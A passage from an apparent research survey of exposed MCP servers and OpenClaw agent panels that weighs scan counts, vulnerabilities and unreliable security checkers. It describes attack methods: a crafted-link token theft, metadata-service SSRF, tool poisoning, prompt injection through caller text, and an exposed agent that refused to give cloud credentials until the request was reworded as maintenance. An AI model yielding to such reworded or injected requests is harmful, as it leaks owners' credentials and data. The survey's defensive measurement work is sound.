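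| Category | Services | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and knowledge | 1,776 | Database queries, agents' stored memories |
| Infrastructure | 1,549 | System control, monitoring, cloud management |
| Content and media | 523 | News, design, video |
| Business operations | 504 | Customer records, recruitment, invoicing |
| Finance | 485 | Market data, cryptocurrency, payments |
| Commerce | 448 | Online shops, travel booking |
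| Communication | 246 | Email, calendars, messaging |
| AI and agents | 128 | Software for coordinating agents |
| Security | 41 | Vulnerability lookups, penetration testing |

These add up to 5,700. Even with the 322 civic and 41 healthcare services that Censys lists separately, the categories cover less than half of the 12,520 services. Some of the rest have no tools, but at least 5,300 list tools whose names didn't match any of the patterns.

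The infrastructure category includes 687 "system control" services, about 5.5% of the total, whose tool names suggest that they can run commands, open a shell or manage processes. Only about 90 have a tool with an explicit name such as `run_command`, `execute_command` or `shell_exec`. Their descriptions often mention shell access or running code as well, so the evidence for these capabilities is stronger for this smaller group than for all 687.

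The true number could still be higher than 90, because some of the servers GuidePoint Security found offer command execution under other names. One calls the tool `bash`, and another calls it `linux_command_run`. A third has a tool called `cc_execute` that passes a written request to Claude Code, an AI coding agent that can run commands. Names can also make a tool look more dangerous than it is. One server's `run_command` tool is supposed to require confirmation before it runs anything, and a command tool may work only inside an isolated test machine.

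Padilla counted 687 tools that offer shell execution without authentication across the 640 confirmed servers. The match with Censys's count of 687 services is a coincidence and doesn't corroborate it. Padilla's count is also hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that only 106 servers exposed tools without a credential on 21 July, since those servers would have to average more than six such tools each to account for all 687. That's possible, because some servers offer dozens of tools, and other runs may have found more open servers. But some of the 687 tools may belong to servers that do ask for a credential.

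Database access is more common than system control. Censys found 1,056 services that appear to offer direct database queries, many of which advertise a tool for running any SQL command. Censys hoped, but could not confirm, that many of these services were templates with no real database behind them. Trend Micro's earlier, smaller scan found a tool named `execute_sql` on 70 hosts.

The same uncertainty applies to tools that could directly affect money or homes. GuidePoint Security found a server offering tools to place stock and cryptocurrency orders, and three installations of the smart-home program Home Assistant on household internet connections in Spain, Poland and Romania. The trading server might be connected to a practice account, and GuidePoint didn't check. It also used an AI model to sort the servers and only spot-checked the results. Studies that call the tools can settle some of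 these cases.

Most of the networks hosting the most services in the Censys data belong to cloud companies. Amazon's two networks host 2,801 services, or 22.4%. Hetzner, a cheap German host popular with individuals and small teams, is next with 567, followed by DigitalOcean, Microsoft, Alibaba, Google and Tencent. This fits the earlier point that rented servers are easy to expose by accident, but companies also use these clouds for servers they intend customers to reach, so the network doesn't show whether an exposure was deliberate.

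Many of the services look like copies. To compare them, Censys took each service's tool names, removed repeats, sorted them and computed a hash, a short code that changes if any name changes. Of the services with tools, 6,043 had a unique set of names, and the rest matched at least one other service. This method can miss copies, because renaming a single tool can make a service look unique. It can also group unrelated servers that use the same names for different tools.

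The most common server names in the Censys survey were LangGraph (362 services), spotlight-mcp (343), LilyAnalyticsMCPServer (263) and news-extractor (262). GuidePoint Security found news-extractor 260 times, 258 of them on a single network where one block of addresses gave identical replies. It excluded the whole cluster, which cut its total by 11%. Censys probably counted the same cluster, but removing it would reduce the Censys total by only 2%.

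### Listed servers and reachable servers

OX Security, a software security company, studied 15,465 entries in directories of MCP servers and published the results in September 2026. The entries pointed to 5,095 different hostnames, an average of about three entries per hostname. The hostname count isn't a count of servers either, because a hosting platform can run many servers under one hostname.

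OX Security's own article in The Hacker News, *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), says the entries came from five registries. Muncaster's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (2026) names three: the official MCP registry, GitHub's registry and a marketplace for the coding assistant Cline.

The directories seem to cover a different population from the internet scans. OX Security found that 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, compared with about 60% of the services that answered at a bare IP address in the Censys data. Some of this gap may come from content delivery networks, which can make a foreign server appear to be in the United States. But a company that wants customers also has more reason to list its server in a directory than someone who exposed a test server by accident.

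A listed server may not be running. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tested 179 endpoints and counted only 76 (42.5%) as reachable. The sample included all 29 remote servers then in the official registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial directory: the 50 most used, those ranked 201 to 250, and those ranked 1,001 to 1,050.

The sample heavily overrepresents the most popular servers, so the result isn't an estimate for the directories as a whole. It may also understate how many servers were running. The researchers counted both HTTP errors and timeouts as failures and interpreted them as signs of neglect. But a live server that requires a login returns the HTTP error 401, so some of the servers they considered abandoned may have been working.

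Larger totals often count software instead of running services. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 unique servers, of which researchers got more than 37,000 running well enough to test. Anyone can download these programs, and most copies may run only on their users' own computers. An internet scan counts only exposed copies, so it can miss some programs entirely and count a popular one hundreds of times.

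OX Security's study also found that about 0.45% of the hostnames, or some 23, used consumer tunnelling services, which suggests that the servers run on personal machines. And 2.3%, or about 117, no longer led anywhere. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner could set up a malicious MCP server there and receive requests from any agent still configured to use the old one. An internet scan would find nothing at such an address until someone registered the domain and set up a server.

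## Counts of OpenClaw control panels and other agent endpoints

An OpenClaw control panel is much easier to recognise than an MCP server. The gateway sends the panel's web page, which has a distinctive title, to any browser that connects, so a scan engine can find panels by searching pages it has already stored. Counts from 2026 still range from about 17,500 to 605,904. Some of that range reflects real growth, especially in late January, but most of it probably comes from differences in what people counted.

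### From 17,500 to 605,904

Censys counted panels on 31 January by searching for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control". Less than a week earlier, it had found only about 1,000. Hunt.io, a company that sells access to a database of scan results, ran a similar search that also included the newer title "OpenClaw Control", and published the results on 3 February in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026).

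Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes a Bitsight probe that could test OpenClaw's default port, 18789, across the whole internet in a few hours. Bitsight ran it every day from 27 January to 8 February and counted the distinct instances found over that period.

SecurityScorecard, which rates the security of companies, released its first count on 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* explains that the team started with page titles and then matched favicons, the small icons browsers show on tabs. The total soon rose to more than 135,000, according to Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026), which contrasts that figure with lower counts "reported the same day".

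The largest totals come from a public "watchboard" of exposed instances. A March blog post, *250,000 AI Agent Instances Exposed on the Internet* (2026), publicised it, and *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) gave the exact number. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) reported a later count more than twice as high. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), an academic classification of agent software, repeats a figure of about 500,000 from "live checks" in late March.

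Two later figures come from Censys data. CyberDesserts, a security publication, queried the data on 31 March for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) and published its search terms. The most recent count is from July, and Sabin reported it in October.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January | Censys | Two page titles | 21,639 |
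| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Three page titles, any port | About 17,500 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz (Bitsight) | Distinct instances on port 18789 over 13 days | Over 30,000 |
| 9 February | Techzine, from SecurityScorecard | Favicon matches | 40,214 |
| 9 February | Techzine, from SecurityScorecard | IP addresses | 28,663 |
| 12 February | Constantinescu, from SecurityScorecard | Instances | Over 135,000 |
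| March | AI Insight Log, from the watchboard | Listed instances | 250,586 |
| Late March | Li and colleagues, repeating others | "Internet-facing" instances | About 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, from Censys | Live instances on four ports | 63,070 |
| Undated, after March | fanweixiao, from the watchboard | Listed instances | 605,904 |
| July | Sabin, from Censys | Control panels | Over 54,000 |

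### Why the counts differ

The early counts agree better than they seem to. SecurityScorecard's first search, by page title, found 24,034 instances, close to the Censys total from nine days earlier. Matching favicons raised this to 40,214, but only 23,505 of those showed an active control panel. The broader fingerprint is a more likely explanation for most of the increase than growth during the investigation, which is how Techzine describes it, because the number of active panels was almost the same as the original title count.

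The 40,214 instances were on 28,663 addresses, an average of 1.4 per address. A gateway can appear twice if its owner leaves port 18789 open and also puts a reverse proxy in front of it on port 443. Counting addresses would remove these duplicates.

The choice of ports affects the count even more. In the Hunt.io data, only 47.3% of the panels were on the default port, 18789, so a scan of that port alone would have missed about half of them. Another 30.1% were on port 80 and 18.9% on port 443, the standard ports for websites. The choice of fingerprint made a smaller difference. On OpenClaw's default ports, Hunt.io found 8,260 instances by their response headers and about 6,800 by an exact match on the page's content.

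The project's name changes could also distort a count. Censys's January query omitted "OpenClaw Control", which hardly mattered then because Cruz first saw a panel with that name on 30 January. A few days later, panels with that name made up 8.8% of those Hunt.io found. The share was 22% by the time of SecurityScorecard's report, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a review of the report against OpenClaw's source code. Someone who kept using the January query would have stopped finding panels as their owners updated the software.

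Bitsight's figure of 30,000 is cumulative over 13 days, so the number of panels online on any one day was lower. It includes panels that were online for only one of those days, and a panel that moved to a new address would probably count twice.

SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 is harder to explain. The number of panels is unlikely to have more than tripled in three days, let alone one, and Bitsight had just spent 13 days scanning the default port and found little more than 30,000. In *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, SecurityScorecard's vice-president Jeremy Turner attributes the continuing rise to adoption, since a first scan normally finds most of the exposure and later scans find less. But the company's scanner may still have been working through the internet, as Censys's was in the first days of its MCP count, or its live dashboard, which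 updates every 15 minutes, may have kept records of panels that had gone offline.

CyberDesserts compared the 135,000 with its own 63,070 and concluded that exposure had fallen by 53% in six weeks, probably because owners had patched their software or closed ports. However, its query covered only port 18789 and three neighbouring ports, so the two totals are too different in scope to show a fall. If 47.3% of panels were still on the default port, as in Hunt.io's data, there would have been about 133,000 on all ports and almost no fall. That share may well have changed by the end of March, so 133,000 isn't a reliable estimate.

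The July count is better evidence of a decline because the March figure also came from Censys data. If the 54,000 panels include those on every port, the number of panels fell by at least 14% between March and July.

The watchboard's totals are probably cumulative, although the board describes the instances as active, according to fanweixiao. Its March total was four times what Censys data showed on the default ports, and it then more than doubled while the Censys figures fell, as would happen if the board never removed old entries. According to AI Insight Log, each record also has an "activity state", which the board would hardly need if it listed only live panels.

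The 500,000 figure falls between the two watchboard readings, so it may come from the same source. Li and colleagues present it as evidence of how people deploy OpenClaw, but they did not scan the internet themselves. Poor data can spread easily in this field. For example, Cruz traced the source of a supposed map of OpenClaw instances that people were sharing online and found that it showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

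The better-documented counts suggest there were roughly 20,000 to 25,000 live panels in early February, at least 63,000 at the end of March and about 54,000 in July.

### Adding two engines together

A note from May 2026 reported 245,000 instances, the sum of 65,000 from Shodan and 180,000 from ZoomEye. That total is correct only if no panel appears in both engines, but many probably do because both scan the same internet.

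If both engines are accurate, the two lists together contain between 180,000 and 245,000 distinct panels. The total is 180,000 if ZoomEye found all 65,000 panels that Shodan did, and 245,000 if the lists don't overlap. Matching the lists by address and port would show how many panels appear on both.

The engines' counts may include stale records, though. Durumeric and colleagues found that 68% of Shodan's records and 10% of ZoomEye's were live. If those shares hold for OpenClaw, Shodan lists 44,200 live panels and ZoomEye lists 18,000, for a total between 44,200 and 62,200, depending on how much their results overlap. The July count from Censys falls within that range. The range is rough and probably too low, because OpenClaw is so new that the engines have had less time to collect dead records of it. Still, stale records could easily affect the total more than the overlap does.

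### What a visible panel proves

The panel's page loads before the visitor enters a token. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* notes that a label the owner adds to the panel is visible before sign-in. A match on the title or favicon therefore shows only that a gateway is reachable, the lowest of the four degrees of openness. It doesn't show whether a stranger can read anything or give the agent orders.

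Whether an exposed gateway requires a credential depends partly on its version. Before the project was named OpenClaw, owners could set the gateway's authentication to "none". Cruz quotes release notes saying that the first version under the new name removed this option. The option has since returned, but OpenClaw advises using it only for trusted setups on loopback, and the setup program doesn't offer it. A gateway that listens beyond loopback won't start without a credential. The *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* found the same rule in the source code of an early February version and dated a stricter form of the check to 26 January.

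The rule could not protect a gateway that listened only on loopback but sat behind a reverse proxy on the same machine. Cruz calls this setup one of the two most common ways people got around OpenClaw's restrictions on remote access, and says it could leave a panel completely open. (The other was a setting that skipped the approval of new browsers but still required a token or password.) Current versions check for the headers that a proxy adds, and OpenClaw says the gateway rejects connections with those headers unless the owner has listed the proxy as trusted.

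A token doesn't help much if it is easy to guess. In February, Bitsight found that OpenClaw accepted "a" as a token. The gateway now rejects blank tokens and published examples, and its security audit warns about any token shorter than 24 characters. Under OpenClaw's sample configuration, ten failed attempts within a minute lock out the visitor's address for five minutes, but someone could still try all 26 single-letter tokens in about ten minutes.

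MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, says a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels on 25 January and could read credentials and run the agents' skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a March report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hundreds of panels had leaked complete configuration files, including API keys. The two accounts may describe the same discovery.

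Hundreds of open panels could have been a large share in late January, when Censys saw about 1,000 in total. A week later, even 900 would have been 4% of the Censys count, and Censys reported that most panels prompted for a token. The share accessible without a token was therefore probably small by February, but none of the totals in the table measures it. SecurityScorecard's "active control panel" might mean only that the sign-in page loaded.

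An intruder who got into a panel could do a great deal. By default, OpenClaw asks a human to approve commands before it runs them, and the *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* criticises SecurityScorecard for leaving this out. But approval is a weak defence here, because someone with full control of the gateway can change the approval settings, and many owners have already relaxed them. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment which found that most users choose "allow always".

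### How a panel comes to be called vulnerable

SecurityScorecard reported that 63% of the instances were vulnerable and that attackers could run their own code on 12,812 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* repeated these figures, as did other outlets. Scanners usually infer vulnerability from the software version, because testing for it directly would mean attacking other people's machines.

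The simplest way to estimate a panel's software version is by its name. OpenClaw fixed the three flaws described in SecurityScorecard's report in version 2026.1.29, just as the project was taking its final name. A panel called "Clawdbot Control" or "Moltbot Control" was therefore almost certainly running an older version. By that test, 78% of the instances SecurityScorecard found were out of date. The name of the JavaScript file that the page loads is a more precise guide because it changes with each build. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* lists eleven of these file names.

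SecurityScorecard's figures are hard to reconcile. It reported that an attacker could run code on 12,812 of the 40,214 instances, or 32%, but it also described 63% as vulnerable, which would be about 25,300. The 63% presumably includes flaws that don't let an attacker run code, or uses a different denominator. The company's own page later gave the share as 35.4%. Patching may explain some of the drop, but so may the growing total. If the number of vulnerable instances had stayed at 25,300, the share would have fallen to 35.4% without any patching once the dashboard listed about 71,600 instances.

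A panel running an old version also isn't necessarily exploitable. As described, none of the three flaws lets a stranger take over a token-protected gateway just by connecting to it. One is in OpenClaw's macOS app, and few of the counted panels are likely to run on a Mac, since 98.6% of the 2,500 addresses that Hunt.io looked up belonged to cloud or hosting companies. Another lets code escape from the container in which the agent runs commands, so an attacker must already have some control over those commands. The third requires the owner to open a malicious link.

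A fourth flaw, CVE-2026-25593, which SecurityScorecard did not include, allowed a local connection to take over a gateway without a credential. It might also have let in remote attackers, because a misconfigured reverse proxy can make their connections look local. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.20, before most of the public panels appeared, so it probably affected few of them.

SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches, which Infosecurity Magazine took as a sign that attackers were already exploiting OpenClaw. But some of those breaches may have involved previous users of the same addresses, since cloud companies reassign addresses between customers and 45% of the instances were on Alibaba Cloud.

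### A flaw that reaches private gateways

The flaw that needs a malicious link, CVE-2026-25253, is especially useful for judging exposure counts because it doesn't require a public gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The control panel reads the address of its gateway from a setting in the link that opened it, called `gatewayUrl`, and doesn't check it.
2. An attacker makes a link in which that address leads to the attacker's own server.
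3. When the owner opens the link, or visits a page that opens it, the panel connects to the attacker's server and sends the stored token.
4. The attacker uses the token to connect to the real gateway, loosens its security settings and runs commands.

A gateway that listens only on loopback is still vulnerable, because the owner's browser makes the first connection from inside the network. The attacker can't reach such a gateway directly in the last step, but a malicious web page can reach it through the owner's browser. Li and colleagues explain that browsers don't block a page from opening this kind of connection to a program on the same machine. Exposure makes the attack easier, because the attacker can use the stolen token directly on a public gateway from anywhere.

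*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* says that anyone who could reach the gateway could download its stored keys from an unprotected page, but the official advisory describes the theft of a token through a link. If the first account were right, an exposure count would be a nearly ideal measure of how many panels were vulnerable. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* also calls all 17,500 panels in Hunt.io's total vulnerable, although the total includes panels named "OpenClaw Control", at least some of which must have had the fix.

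CVE-2026-25253 put at risk anyone who used an unpatched panel in a browser, whether or not their gateway was public. An exposure count includes patched panels that were safe from it and leaves out unpatched ones on private machines. Private gateways were probably much more numerous than public ones. Li and colleagues report more than three million monthly users in late April. If only a tenth of them ran their own gateway, private gateways would have outnumbered the 63,070 public ones in the March count by nearly four to one.

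The flaw was still hard to exploit on a large scale. CISA, America's cybersecurity agency, judged that attackers could not automate it, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). Each victim had to open a link or visit a page, so an attacker needed more than a list of 40,000 addresses.

### Other agent endpoints

OpenClaw also accounts for much of the 63% growth in Censys's broader count of 44 AI products between October 2025 and July 2026. Its first version came out in November 2025, so its panels could not have been in the October total. If the July total includes all 54,000 of them, they make up just over half of the 104,000 increase, and growth without them would have been about 30%.

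Only some of the 44 products are agent software, meaning they let a language model choose and carry out steps. OpenClaw clearly is, and its panels make up about a fifth of the total. The workflow program n8n makes up another 43%, but it is a borderline case because its workflows can involve an agent or just follow fixed steps. Langflow, a tool for building agents, grew by 169% in the same nine months, according to the Censys preview. LiteLLM, which nearly doubled, is not agent software. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a hub through which other programs reach commercial language models. It may still be a valuable target because it holds the keys to those models.

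The agent share of the 268,000 systems is therefore at least 20%, or at least about 63% if every n8n installation is counted as an agent. About 77,000 of the n8n installations were running a version with at least one recent critical flaw, but Sabin notes that the findings don't establish whether attackers could exploit them.

Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, contrasts the 63% with growth of 4% in exposed industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power grids and water supplies. The 4% also covers a longer period, from 2024 to early 2026, so the difference in growth rates is even greater. The 4% was originally 7%, based on a count of 138,000 systems in 2026, but Censys then inspected them more closely and removed about 4,000 that were probably not real.

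That correction made the problem look smaller, which went against the company's commercial interest. Censys, Bitsight, SecurityScorecard and Hunt.io all sell data or services that help customers find exposed systems, and the OpenClaw watchboard advertises a product for running agents securely, so they all benefit from high, alarming totals. They also have the best data, because few others can scan the whole internet every day. Their incentive is a reason to check what a count includes, particularly when the systems counted are called "vulnerable". Checking is much easier when companies publish their queries, as Censys and Hunt.io did.

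The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that reports exposed systems to the people responsible for them, has recently started counting a different kind of agent, built for hacking. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), published on 25 November, announced daily scans for 15 programs in which language models look for vulnerable systems and break into them with little human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*, put the number of exposed instances at about 4,200 worldwide.

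## Studies that call the tools: what lies behind an open server

A tool named `execute_sql` might give access to a company's payroll or to an empty practice database, and an outsider usually has to run it to find out. Wiz, Padilla, and Zhou and colleagues all did some of this testing on live servers. Other researchers avoided the question of permission by running copies of server software on their own machines.

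### How often a call returns real data

The most useful figures come from Wiz, which found that about 42% of the exposed servers in organisations' cloud environments returned real data when it called a tool. About 10% exposed a sensitive backend, which is the database, mailbox or other system that the server works with. About 70% listed all their tools to a stranger. If the servers that returned data were all among them, about three in five listing servers also gave out real data.

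Real data isn't necessarily private. At most about a quarter of the servers that returned real data led to a sensitive backend, and Wiz notes that many servers allow anonymous access by design. Wiz doesn't say when it tested the servers or how many it tested, so the margin of error for these percentages is unknown.

Zhou and colleagues found much less when they inspected a random selection of open servers from across the internet. Most were tests or demonstrations, and they reported only one, the customer-management server, as exposing sensitive data. They don't say how many servers they inspected, so the rate could match Wiz's figure of one in ten or be far below it.

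A lower rate across the whole internet would make sense, because Wiz sees the cloud accounts of organisations, which have customer databases and internal mailboxes to connect, while an internet scan also finds hobby projects and abandoned demonstrations. If the Wiz shares applied to the 11,379 services that listed tools in the Censys data, about 1,600 of them would have a sensitive backend. The true number is probably lower, but even a tenth of that estimate would be 160 services.

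### What a stranger could reach

Wiz traces most of the problem to stored credentials. The owner gives the MCP server a password or token for an internal system, and the server uses it on behalf of anyone who calls. A stranger can therefore reach the internal system through the server without logging in, even if that system's own login is secure.

Access to sensitive data was the most common problem. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance, and another gave access to an internal issue tracker that contained security cases and passwords. A third exposed a company's records of the flaws in its software, down to the file and line. The customer-management server that Zhou and colleagues found also belongs in this group.

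The next most common problem was tools that could create, change or delete records in customer databases, cloud infrastructure and the systems that control who can log in. One server for managing teams offered a tool that sends texts and emails to groups of people. Wiz called none of these tools, so it can't confirm that they would have worked for a stranger.

Servers that could run code or reach into a private network were the rarest. Some had a tool that ran commands. Others fetched any web address the caller supplied, including internal addresses the caller could not reach directly, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. An attacker can use it to query the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine gets temporary credentials for its cloud account. Wiz obtained such credentials from what it calls a small but confirmed number of hosts.

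Some servers exposed a whole agent through a single tool. The agent could run commands on the machine and treated every request as a prompt, so only the model's judgement limited what a stranger could do. One such agent refused a blunt request for cloud credentials but returned them when Wiz described the same step as routine maintenance, a change in wording that would not have affected an ordinary permission check.

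Wiz also found tools that simply returned secrets, such as server logs with API keys in them.

Owners may not notice any of this. The backend receives a well-formed request with the correct credential, just as it does when a legitimate user calls, so no failed logins trigger an alert. A lack of reported break-ins is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used these servers.

### Tests for particular flaws

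A server can also have flaws that let callers do things its tools were not meant to do. Padilla searched for these flaws with a program that runs 34 tests. Thirteen only inspect a server's descriptions and settings, while the other 21 interact with it, for example by sending an unusual input and checking whether the reply is longer or slower than normal. The program scores each finding from 0 to 100, and Padilla manually reviewed those that scored 70 or more.

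The study tested 414 of the 640 confirmed servers and produced 68 security advisories. Nineteen were public when Padilla wrote the paper, and the other 49 were under a 90-day embargo to give maintainers time to fix the flaws. In one published case, a search tool passed its input to a database without checking it, which let a caller retrieve more than the search should return. In another, a server inserted callers' text into its language model's instructions, which let a stranger rewrite those instructions.

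A third case involved a tool that would fetch any web address. When Padilla pointed it at the cloud metadata service, the reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for other addresses. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service and that its cloud credentials were therefore accessible. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a metadata service normally answers within milliseconds, so the connection may have timed out. Wiz has stronger evidence for its cases because it received credentials, though obtaining them was more intrusive.

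The automated tests flagged many more problems than the 68 advisories cover. They flagged 38 servers for possible command injection, where a server runs part of a caller's input as a command, and 29 for possible server-side request forgery. They also flagged 47 servers for tool poisoning, which includes hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. Padilla has not measured how often each test is wrong and asks readers to treat these counts as estimates.

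The 68 advisories are more reliable because they passed a manual review, but a single researcher did all of it, and Padilla acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias. The advisories also can't be converted into a share of the 414 servers, because each one describes a software package that might run on many of those servers or only one. According to the paper, the interactive tests used stdio, which works only with a local subprocess, so some of the tests may have run on local copies.

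The remaining 226 servers rejected every probe, sent replies the program could not use, or went offline before testing. Padilla says it is impossible to estimate the bias from leaving them out. The tested group is probably somewhat less secure than the full 640, because servers that reject every probe are likely to be better protected.

The study also counted 687 tools that can run shell commands, which Padilla inferred from their names, descriptions and declared inputs. The match with the Censys count of 687 services is a coincidence. Neither number shows how many servers would run a stranger's commands. Padilla sent nothing stronger than harmless commands that print text, and the paper doesn't report how many tools ran them.

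### Flaws in servers that require a login

Zhou and colleagues tested OAuth on 119 servers and found flaws in all of them, with 39 having flaws in three or more of the study's four categories. On 114 servers, anyone could register a new client and choose any return address, which is where the login server sends the code that grants access. On 81, a client could skip or weaken a safeguard called PKCE, which stops a thief from using a stolen code. On 72, the consent page didn't show the user where the code would go.

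Open registration makes the crafted-link attack described earlier easier, because the attacker can register their own return address and then send the victim a link to the genuine login page. Seven of the nine entries the researchers obtained in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities were for open registration.

The high rate partly reflects the choice of servers, since all 119 let clients register automatically. Open registration can't affect the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise automatic registration, though they may have other flaws. The counts for the nine types of flaw add up to 335, not the stated total of 325.

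These flaws endanger the server's users more than the server itself. A stranger who finds the server in a scan still has to trick someone into opening a link, and then gets access to only that person's account. With an open server that has a sensitive backend, the stranger doesn't have to trick anyone, so a count of such servers is a better measure of immediate danger.

### Why automated checkers are unreliable

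Nobody can examine thousands of servers by hand, so most claims about MCP servers in general come from automated security checkers. Some read a server's source code, while others inspect its tool list or how it behaves when running.

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such checkers can be trusted. The researchers built MCPZoo, the collection of server software mentioned earlier, by having AI agents turn public code into working servers. The agents worked out what each program needed, tried to start it, and diagnosed and tried to fix any failures. The researchers then exchanged real MCP messages with the servers to confirm that they worked. About 58% of the unique servers ran well enough to test.

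Existing checkers rated 96.89% of the servers as risky. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different checkers often gave inconsistent results. The 96.89% therefore can't be used as an estimate of how many servers are dangerous. The share of correct alerts doesn't provide that estimate either, because a server with ten alerts has a real flaw if even one of them is correct.

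In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five checkers on the same 100 servers. They ran local copies in an isolated environment and counted a report as confirmed only if they could reproduce the effect it described.

| Checker | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep, which matches code against fixed rules | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's model-based checker | 191 | 70 | 37% |
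| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model reading the code unaided | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP, built by the researchers | 150 | 124 | 83% |

The checkers made different kinds of mistakes. Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that no caller could reach or misuse. AI-Infra-Guard treated ordinary error messages as leaks, and the unaided model proposed attacks that combined tools with no real connection between them. Some of the unconfirmed SCAN-MCP reports may still be correct, because the researchers could not reproduce effects that depended on accounts or storage services they didn't have.

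Even the best checker missed many flaws. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed flaws in single tools that SCAN-MCP missed, and SCAN-MCP found 78 that AI-Infra-Guard missed. Both checkers found only 27 of the same flaws.

SCAN-MCP also found 19 confirmed flaws that involved several tools. For example, if a server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, a caller could write a blocked command into a file and then run the file. None of the 19 attacks worked when the researchers called only the last tool in the sequence. Sorting servers by the names of individual tools can therefore miss some of the danger.

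Other studies also found many false alarms. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), for example, reports that 56% of 294 findings from its own scanner were correct. One person judged all the findings and counted undecidable cases as false, so the true share may be a little higher. The sample had 42 findings from each of seven classes, regardless of how common each class was, so 56% may not be the rate for the scanner's full output.

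A second AI agent can remove some false alarms, but the result depends on which agent does the review. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used an agent based on Google's Gemini to examine the code of 19,000 MCP projects, and it flagged 17,558 flaws. A second agent using the same model removed obvious errors and kept just over 15,000, or about 85%. An agent based on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined a random sample of 2,287 flagged flaws and upheld only 438, or 19%.

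Checkers can also miss deliberately malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested mcp-scan on 120 such servers built for the study, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and the checker detected four. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a test of Cisco's mcp-scanner on MCP servers that the researchers had tampered with. It caught 15.9% of the attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 16.3%, so it did no better than chance. In that test it scanned only the tool list, and it missed reworded instructions and changes to the underlying code.

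OpenClaw skills have the same problem. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. In a smaller set with reference judgements, the scanners caught 22% to 61% of the skills that should have been flagged.

The share of servers flagged also depends on which alerts count. Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, reports on a scan of 33,563 server builds by the company Island. The scan found a concern in 49% of them, excluding purely informational results, and 36% matched a rule Island considered a priority. Island did not class the priority matches as confirmed vulnerabilities. A headline could therefore call 36%, 49% or 97% of MCP servers risky without showing how many are exploitable.

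### What researchers can do without permission

Interacting more with a server can teach researchers more about it, but also puts its owner and users at greater risk. The table shows what each kind of test can establish.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who did it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List the tools | What the server says it can do | Whether the tools run and what is behind them | Censys |
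| Call tools that read data | Whether a stranger gets data, and of what kind | Whether the data is genuine, and whether writing works | Wiz |
| Send inputs designed to reveal a flaw | Whether the server reacts as a flawed one would | How far an intruder could get | Padilla |
| Call tools that change data | Whether a stranger can alter or delete records | Whether anyone has done so | None of these studies |
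| Run a copy of the software | Which attacks work on the code, even destructive ones | How live servers are set up and what they connect to | Chen and colleagues, Zha and colleagues |

The main objection to testing live servers is that their owners have not agreed to it. Laws such as America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act depend on whether access was authorised, and an owner who forgot to set up a login has not clearly authorised anyone. The objection is stronger for tool calls than for handshakes, because a public server is meant to answer handshakes but may hold data its owner never meant to share.

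Padilla defends the tests under the Menlo Report, a 2012 set of ethical principles for computer research. Padilla considers the principle of respect for persons satisfied because the servers were publicly reachable without authentication and the study kept no personal data. But being able to reach a server doesn't mean anyone consented to the tests, and the people whose records are on it usually had no say in how its owner set it up. The claim that every tested server was reachable without authentication also appears to conflict with the fact that 34 audited servers had OAuth, unless those servers answered some requests without it.

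Reading a server's data can do harm even if nothing on the server changes. Wiz saw a named person's retirement balance and doesn't say whether it told the owners of the servers it tested. Even Padilla's database test, which measured only the size of the reply, made the server send extra records to a stranger.

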